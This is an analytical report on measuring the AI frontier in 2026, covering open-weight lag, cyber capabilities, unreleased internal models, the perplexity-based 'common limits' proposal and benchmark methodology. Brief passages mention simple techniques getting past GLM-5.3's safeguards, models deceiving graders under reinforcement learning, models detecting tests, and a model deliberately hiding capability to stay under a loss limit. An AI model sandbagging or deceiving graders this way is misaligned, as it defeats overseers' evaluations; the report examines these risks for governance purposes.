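*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) fits a straight line to open-weight models' lag behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line, extended forward, reaches zero around December 3, 2026.

Despite the title, Dborin didn't trust this forecast. Repeating the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the other lags had grown moderately.

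On December 3, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leaders. Raschka used the Progress Index, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast. But closed models also held the top two places on the Intelligence Index in mid-November.

One problem with the trend line is that the coding lag has already fallen from 15 months to one or two, so further declines in coding can add little to the trend. There is also reason to expect the lag to stop short of zero. According to Cloutier and colleagues, other laboratories catch up by working out what the leader did and copying it, sometimes by training on the leader's answers. Copying can shorten the lag, but to eliminate it, an open-weight developer would have to make the advance itself.

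Dborin's check has weaknesses of its own. The 18 measures aren't independent, because four are combined indices and some of those overlap with the individual tests. Several others are old, saturated tests. If the best closed model scored 99% two years ago and the best open-weight model scores 98.5% now, the lag can be very long but is almost useless as a measure of ability. This may account for some of the growing lags.

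### Models that run on one graphics card

A model's weights aren't much use without the hardware to run them. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, almost 16 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. A person with one such card has to wait for a much smaller model that is equally good.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on an RTX 5090 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

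No direct update exists for 2026, but Mozilla's September report comes closest. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best model that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 points below the top score, and the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below. Converting the 23-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first matched the single-processor model's score on the same version of the index.

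In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecasts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 gaming card by late 2027, and he calls this conservative. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If both are right, the lag on a gaming card would be about two years, longer than the year or less that Epoch AI found. One speaker's forecast is much weaker evidence than Epoch AI's measurements, but Epoch AI's finding is now more than a year old and may no longer hold.

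### How long a restricted ability stays restricted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organizations, because the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, the researchers concluded that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also had strong cyber capabilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

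Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's tests also indicate that the model is dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000.

On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview, but an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into a particular system. Open-weight models can therefore give attackers a new ability even while falling further behind on an index.

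An index can also average skills that carry very different risks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures comparing GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

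GLM-5.3 had no lag at all in finding vulnerabilities, but it was far behind in exploiting them.

A model's lag on cybersecurity can also differ from its overall lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but four months behind on cybersecurity. Kimi K3, by contrast, was relatively weaker on cybersecurity. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but the joint British and American assessment found its cybersecurity ability significantly below that of the newest leading models.

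The gap also depends on the length of the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reports tests of GLM-5.2 on short tasks and on simulated networks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the model did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, where one test was a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

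Both lags were at or below the short end of the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that these lags don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

For people defending computer systems, the shortest plausible lag matters more than the average. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Suppose a hospital network needs six months to replace its vulnerable software. With a seven-month lag it would finish in time, but with a four-month lag attackers would have two months to break in. Attackers need only one capable open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once people have copied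 the weights.

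## Unreleased models and measurements taken during training

The rankings described so far include only models that outsiders could test. Developers also use stronger models internally, some of which they never release. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed some facts about their internal models.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

Anthropic disclosed two internal models in August 2026, in a report on the risks of its models as of July 15. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, Model 1 is broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic will use it only internally. The commentary suggests this may be because Anthropic specialized the model for internal work, or because it thinks releasing the model would be too dangerous or would help competitors too much.

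The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress according to the commentary. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

The commentary assumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. That may be too strong. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor on the researcher test, so a higher score there doesn't reliably mean a later generation. The two results would be consistent if Anthropic had trained Model 2 mostly for research work.

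Anthropic's index, the AECI, first appeared in the documentation for Mythos Preview, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. It uses Epoch AI's method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks added. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* says the AECI data covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Because few results link the internal data to the public data, AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

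OpenAI and Anthropic have since published charts that include unreleased models. OpenAI's November chart includes one that predicts text better than GPT-6.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The chart that Kaplan published on December 4 includes three internal Anthropic models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's outside review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. By contrast, the capability tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November cover only public models.

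METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and its benchmark evidence comes from the AECI. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

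METR also saw estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of Anthropic's forecasts, but the company didn't let it describe them publicly. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Internal access can still let reviewers reach conclusions that they couldn't reach from public tests. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report along with other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

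Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three kinds of figures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The figures would help outsiders follow the pace of development, but they don't measure how capable the best internal model is. How well a model predicts text is a partial measure of its capability, and a developer can test this before the model is finished.

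### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a developer can check at any point how well the model predicts held-out text, meaning text that isn't in the training data. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all of them. Perplexity is e^loss, which is why OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity". Lower is better for both.

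Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The example below uses invented probabilities for two models.

| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 25% | 1.39 | 25% | 1.39 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
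| Loss (average) | | 1.46 | | 1.23 |
| Perplexity | | 4.3 | | 3.4 |

Model A was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Software can store each token in −log₂(probability) bits, so likely tokens take up little space. A million tokens would take about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

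Unlike a benchmark score, the loss doesn't depend on a harness, a grader or a level of reasoning effort. The best models' benchmark scores can also bunch together near 100%. The loss has no such maximum, though it does have an unknown lower limit.

### Pachocki's case for loss as a basic measure

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. On this view, other methods draw on what pretraining produced, so progress in compression is the basic thing to track. Publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that.

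Pachocki also argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. A falling loss could therefore be an early sign of abilities that nobody is testing for yet, no matter how much of the development work AI had taken over. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Writing out reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so a developer can't improve the figure by letting the model think for longer.

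OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out code from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure depends on treating 2022 to early 2026 as one period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most a year apart. It then barely changed for most of the next three years, and GPT-5.2's loss is close to GPT-4's. A single line through the whole period averages the early drop with the flat years that followed. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

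Don't Worry About the Vase takes the flat stretch to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. Don't Worry About the Vase also relays two doubts about the chart. OpenAI may not have corrected for changing its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer and longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some progress. Toby Ord, the philosopher who studied the cost of reasoning models, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small.

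The link between loss and ability is also hard to separate from other changes. OpenAI's newest models have the lowest losses, but they also benefit from several years of improvements in reinforcement learning. The mathematics results fit Pachocki's argument but don't show how much pretraining contributed.

### The proposed common limits

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months at the pace since February, or in about three to four years at the earlier pace. Pachocki also expects the usual methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable at that level, and models to get better at detecting when people are testing them.

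In response, Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The industry would then agree on the next limit. Before using models in the new range, developers would agree on how to evaluate them and how to challenge one another's safety arguments.

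Pachocki's own post describes four weaknesses, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). One is that loss is hard to compare between companies, and another is that it doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. Loss is also far removed from any evaluation people could act on, because a loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model can break into a bank.

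The fourth weakness is that the lowest possible loss is unknown. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. On OpenAI's code, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would be a quarter of the possible improvement if the lowest possible loss were 0.31, and half if it were 0.61.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

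Differences between tokenizers also make loss per token hard to compare across models. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 20. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80, although they predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier. The same difference distorts slopes, because an equal improvement on the whole passage looks 20% smaller when divided by 25 tokens instead of 20.

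Testers could avoid this by using one shared text and dividing the total by the text's length in characters. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could set up a shared dataset fairly easily.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table sets OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
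| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

The result probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, because Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores on its public index, 142.7 and 147.1.

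The table also contains some evidence for loss as a measure of ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, with a loss 0.028 lower, scores 10 points higher. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would explain less than one point of the 22-point gap in their scores. One pair can't establish a rate, but it suggests that loss tracks ability among models with similar later training. Kaplan accepts a version of this, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. For an outsider, a sudden drop in loss is good evidence that a stronger base model exists, but progress may continue even when the loss curve is flat.

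The other objections are to using loss as a limit. A company that only reports its loss has some commercial reason to make it look low, but under a limit it would want the loss to look high. Kaplan warns that changes to the training recipe or the evaluation format can change the measured loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, and Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

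A subtler version would still defeat a limit. If a model with a loss of 0.70 gave a probability of one in a billion to 1% of tokens, its loss would rise to about 0.90, close to GPT-4o's. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who could inspect the training data and code would catch a crude trick like this, and could retrain the model briefly to bring out its hidden ability. They are less sure what auditors should do if a company changes its tokenizer or trains the model to predict several tokens at once, since the company might have good reasons for either.

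Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, and a model can sometimes earn one by deceiving the grader. Lorica reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that Anthropic also worries companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

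### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

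ECI score = constant + a × loss + b × release date.

The coefficient b, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight score rose, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Web text, code and a mixture of other data gave similar results, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's curve might only reflect a growing emphasis on code.

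Tracking models by loss therefore also requires their release dates. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores, and two models with the same loss released a year apart would differ by about seven points. That is nearly as large as the average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026.

The estimate implies that once companies reached a limit, progress would continue at about half its usual speed. The interval covers slowdowns from a quarter to almost two thirds. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models, especially if the limit left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

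The estimate could be too high or too low. Companies would move staff and computing to reinforcement learning, which might raise the gain at a fixed loss. But open-weight developers can train on answers from closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may also come from better pretraining in closed models, and a limit would slow those models too. Tuning models more closely to benchmarks would also raise the estimate without making them much more useful.

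Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support Pachocki's limits but prefer other ways of slowing development. They think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such an AI could probably build even better systems despite the limits.

Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is overhang, their term for progress that companies have discovered but not yet used. If a limit held for a year while training methods kept improving at the 2026 pace, a company that then broke the limit could train one model that cut the loss by 0.156 at once. Anyone who stole the methods could do the same. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods. They still think the basic proposal would help, provided that a reasonable third party decides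 when a company has reached the limit, because it would provide more time and the industry could improve the standard later.

### Counting training compute instead

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The published version doesn't show whether the company lowered its loss by using more computation or by using it better. Some laws already use compute to pick out the most advanced models, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation for pretraining is

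operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

| | EU AI Act (2024) | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What counts | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
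| Above the threshold | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer can contest this | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Below the threshold | The European Commission can still designate the model because of its abilities | The model is not a "frontier model" |

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. Claude models held or shared first place in public rankings for most of the second half of that year. This shows that a company can be at the frontier while most of its models are below the threshold. The leading model may still have exceeded it, because the exceptions may well be the largest and most capable models.

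A model's legal status depends on which training operations are counted. If a model took 6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and as many again for reinforcement learning, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold, though pretraining alone would be well below it. Reinforcement learning now often takes more chip time than pretraining, but chips spend much of that time generating text, when they usually do fewer operations per hour. A developer therefore has to count the operations at each stage and can't infer the total from the model's size or chip time.

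The European threshold has the opposite problem. Most leading models probably exceed it, but so does Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024 and is far behind the leaders of 2026. The threshold is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for identifying the best ones.

Better training methods will make any fixed compute threshold less reliable. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is confident that the company's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, so a regulator watching only compute would have missed it. Better pretraining methods would show up in the loss even if compute stayed the same.

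In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws for frontier AI largely assume that larger-scale pretraining is the route to greater ability. Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach might be stalling as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. The loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen faster than before, so any stall there was temporary. But the point about reasoning still applies, because neither legal threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers.

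California's law applies to some unreleased models. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. But this requirement doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the company's most capable model.

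## How to record where the frontier lies on a given date

Two careful testers can rank the same models differently, because a score depends on who ran the test, what software they used and how much the run cost. A record of the frontier has to include enough of these details for a reader to tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because the test conditions favoured it.

### Who ran the test, and how

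Many published scores come from the developers themselves. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, counted 100 models on one leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, and only one of the results was independently verified.

A developer's own benchmark run can produce different scores from the public leaderboard even if nobody cheats. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI software, reports that on one benchmark Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4% on the public leaderboard, while in Anthropic's own run they scored 29.0% and 24.7%. Anthropic considers the two sets of results equal within noise. Opus 5 led in both, but its lead was 8.6 points on the leaderboard and only 4.3 in Anthropic's run. A rival that scored 23% would rank above Fable 5 on the leaderboard but below it on Anthropic's figures.

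Developers also choose which results to publish. To limit the effect on its index, Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

The harness can affect a score as much as the tester can. Digital Applied reports that three agent systems running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Reasoning effort can matter even more. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, 58. At low effort it scored 35, one point below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort.

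A model can also score higher because its developers knew the questions, as Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness suggest. Testers have responded by keeping more of their material secret. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that uses private questions or answers from 40% in September to 60% in October. With the October revision, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Secrecy may explain only part of that change, because the new tests also include more science, where open-weight models did especially badly.

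Test questions are hard to keep secret because testers usually have to send them to the developer's computers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required every user to let it keep prompts for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the makers of ARC-AGI declined to run their private test on those terms.

### Scores that include another model's answers

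Some scores for Anthropic's Fable models include answers from a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when safeguards flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some benchmarks contain far more of the flagged topics than ordinary use does.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on help from other models. Vals AI, a testing company, let two older Claude models step in when Fable 5.1 refused. On SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.9% with their help and 10.7% when Vals AI counted every assisted task as a failure, so 32 of the 60 tasks it solved involved another model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where they helped with 23 of 267 tasks, the score fell from 85.0% to 79.0%.

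The same choice moved the older Fable 5 from second to 94th on GPQA Diamond, the science test. It scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*). Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell by only 0.2 points, so a reader who looked only at the index would have missed the drop in rank.

The combined score is the relevant one for customers who have fallback switched on, and the stricter score is the relevant one for those who don't. Agents' Last Exam, another test, also reported results for only the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. This isolates the model's own work, but which tasks count then depends on Anthropic's filters.

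None of these methods measures the underlying model's full ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Vellum attributes the difference to the safeguards.

A model's safeguards can also change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned to the market after its withdrawal in June, the data company Mercor tested it again. It scored 54.8% on Mercor's software test, about 10 points lower than in June. Anthropic had added a cybersecurity filter, which also flagged harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still ranked first, but it might have lost first place if its lead had been smaller.

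### How large a lead the number of tasks can support

A model that scores 70% on 100 tasks might have scored 65% or 75% on another 100 tasks of the same kind. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 4.6 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 61% to 79%. When two models are compared, luck affects both scores, which multiplies the margin by √2 if the results are independent. A model then needs a lead of about 13 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

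| Number of tasks | 95% interval around 70% | Lead needed over a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | ±9 points | 13 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.4 points | 2 points |

The physics test in Artificial Analysis' index has 40 questions, and its software test, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode with 46%, ahead of three models with 42%. The margin of error for the 46% score is about ±8.5 points for a single run. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which could narrow the margin to ±5 points at best, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen.

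A smaller lead can be convincing when both models take the same tasks, because the analyst can ignore tasks on which they did equally well. Kaliaperumal tested a small open-weight model on 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with one answer per problem, and 62 when it wrote four answers and software chose the most common one. The p-value was 0.48, which implies that the two methods differed on 18 problems. Voting was right on 11 of those and the single answer on seven. Eighteen coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 48% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, voting would have had to be right on 14 of the 18, a lead of ten points.

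Readers also need to check whether a tester's "±" is a standard error or a 95% interval. Vals AI gives Fable 5.1's SRE Bench score as 22.9% ± 2.6. With 262 tasks, 2.6 points is one standard error, so the 95% interval is ±5.1.

### Ratings from votes on Arena

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and only then sees the names. Software turns the votes into ratings with the formula

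chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

The rating method chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, and B wins 64% against model C, each is about 100 points ahead of the next. The formula predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared them. A rating based on 1,200 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of about 10 points.

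In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some large developers could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. A developer can use that data to train models that Arena's voters will like.

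Private testing can raise a rating even if every version is equally good. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will on average be overrated by about 20 points. That is nearly the whole gap between the four leading companies in March 2026.

Arena, then called LMArena, replied that any developer could test models before release, so it wasn't unfair if some chose to test more than others. It disputed some of the study's figures and argued that any advantage from luck disappears as visitors vote on the released model. That is a good answer to the problem of luck, but a developer with 27 versions can also find the one whose style voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

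Arena later said that, after heavy private testing, it would mark a rating as provisional until enough new votes came in. It also began to correct ratings by default for the length and formatting of answers. An Arena rating is still useful evidence of which answers people prefer, but it needs a date, a vote count and the exact model version. The version matters because the experimental Llama 4 model that Meta entered on Arena ranked far higher than the one it released to the public.

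### What an entry should contain

A useful entry needs ten fields, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Date | Treating an old leader as the current one |
| Model version, including safeguards and fallback | Crediting a model with another model's answers |
| Reasoning effort | Comparing one model's best setting with another's cheapest |
| Harness | Crediting the model with gains from the software around it |
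| Tester | Treating a developer's chosen results as independent |
| Score with interval, and version of the test | Mistaking luck or a change in the questions for a change in ability |
| Cost per task | Overlooking that a higher score came from spending more |
| Time taken | Choosing a model that is too slow for the job |
| Whether the weights are open | Assuming that a customer can run the model privately, or that the developer can withdraw it |
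| Whether the model is public | Recommending a model that customers can't use |

Published rankings omit the interval more often than any other field. A reader can estimate it from the number of tasks if the test marks each one as passed or failed, but not for an index that combines several kinds of score.

### The public frontier in early December 2026

The table gives the latest dated result for five measures. All the models are public, and "gap" marks a field that still needs filling.

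| Measure | Model and effort | Harness | Result | Cost and time per task | Tester and date | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Claude Fable 5.2, max, with fallback | Tester's own | 65 on the Intelligence Index; interval: gap | $26.54, 44 minutes | Artificial Analysis, November | Closed |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5.5, max | Stirrup | 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, ±5 to ±8.5 points | Gap | Artificial Analysis, October 27 | Closed |
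| Score for under $1 a task | GPT-6.2 Sol, max | Tester's own | 57 on the Intelligence Index; interval: gap | About $0.94; time: gap | Artificial Analysis, November 17 | Closed |
| Open-weight models | Kimi K3.1 Pro; effort: gap | Gap | 337 on the Progress Index; interval: gap | Gap | Raschka, from Artificial Analysis' scores, December 3 | Open |
| Task length | Gap | Gap | Up to 27 hours at 50% success; interval: gap | Gap | Kinniment and colleagues, November 20 | Gap |

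The overall result comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. According to Raschka, Fable 5.2 was still the highest-scoring public model on December 3. But Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in late November, so even first place depends on who does the testing.

Fable 5.2 also costs 2.6 times as much per task as Opus 5.5, which held the record among public models in late October with 58 points at $10.04 per task. Fable 5.2 scored seven points higher on nearly the same set of tests. It costs twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 did at maximum effort, even though Anthropic cut its input and output prices by 20%, so it must use far more tokens.

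The coding result is more than five weeks old and predates both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it shows who led in late October but not who leads now. Artificial Analysis' separate coding index doesn't settle the question either. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on that index by 70 to 67, with each model run in its own developer's harness. The two were tied six days later, and in November Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra.

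The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported is probably the least precise figure in the table. METR said in March that its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 13 to 54 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was proportionally wider, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to find the same tasks hard, but METR still advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

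### Checking forecasts against the record

A forecast is hard to check if the record it refers to is hard to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

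| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
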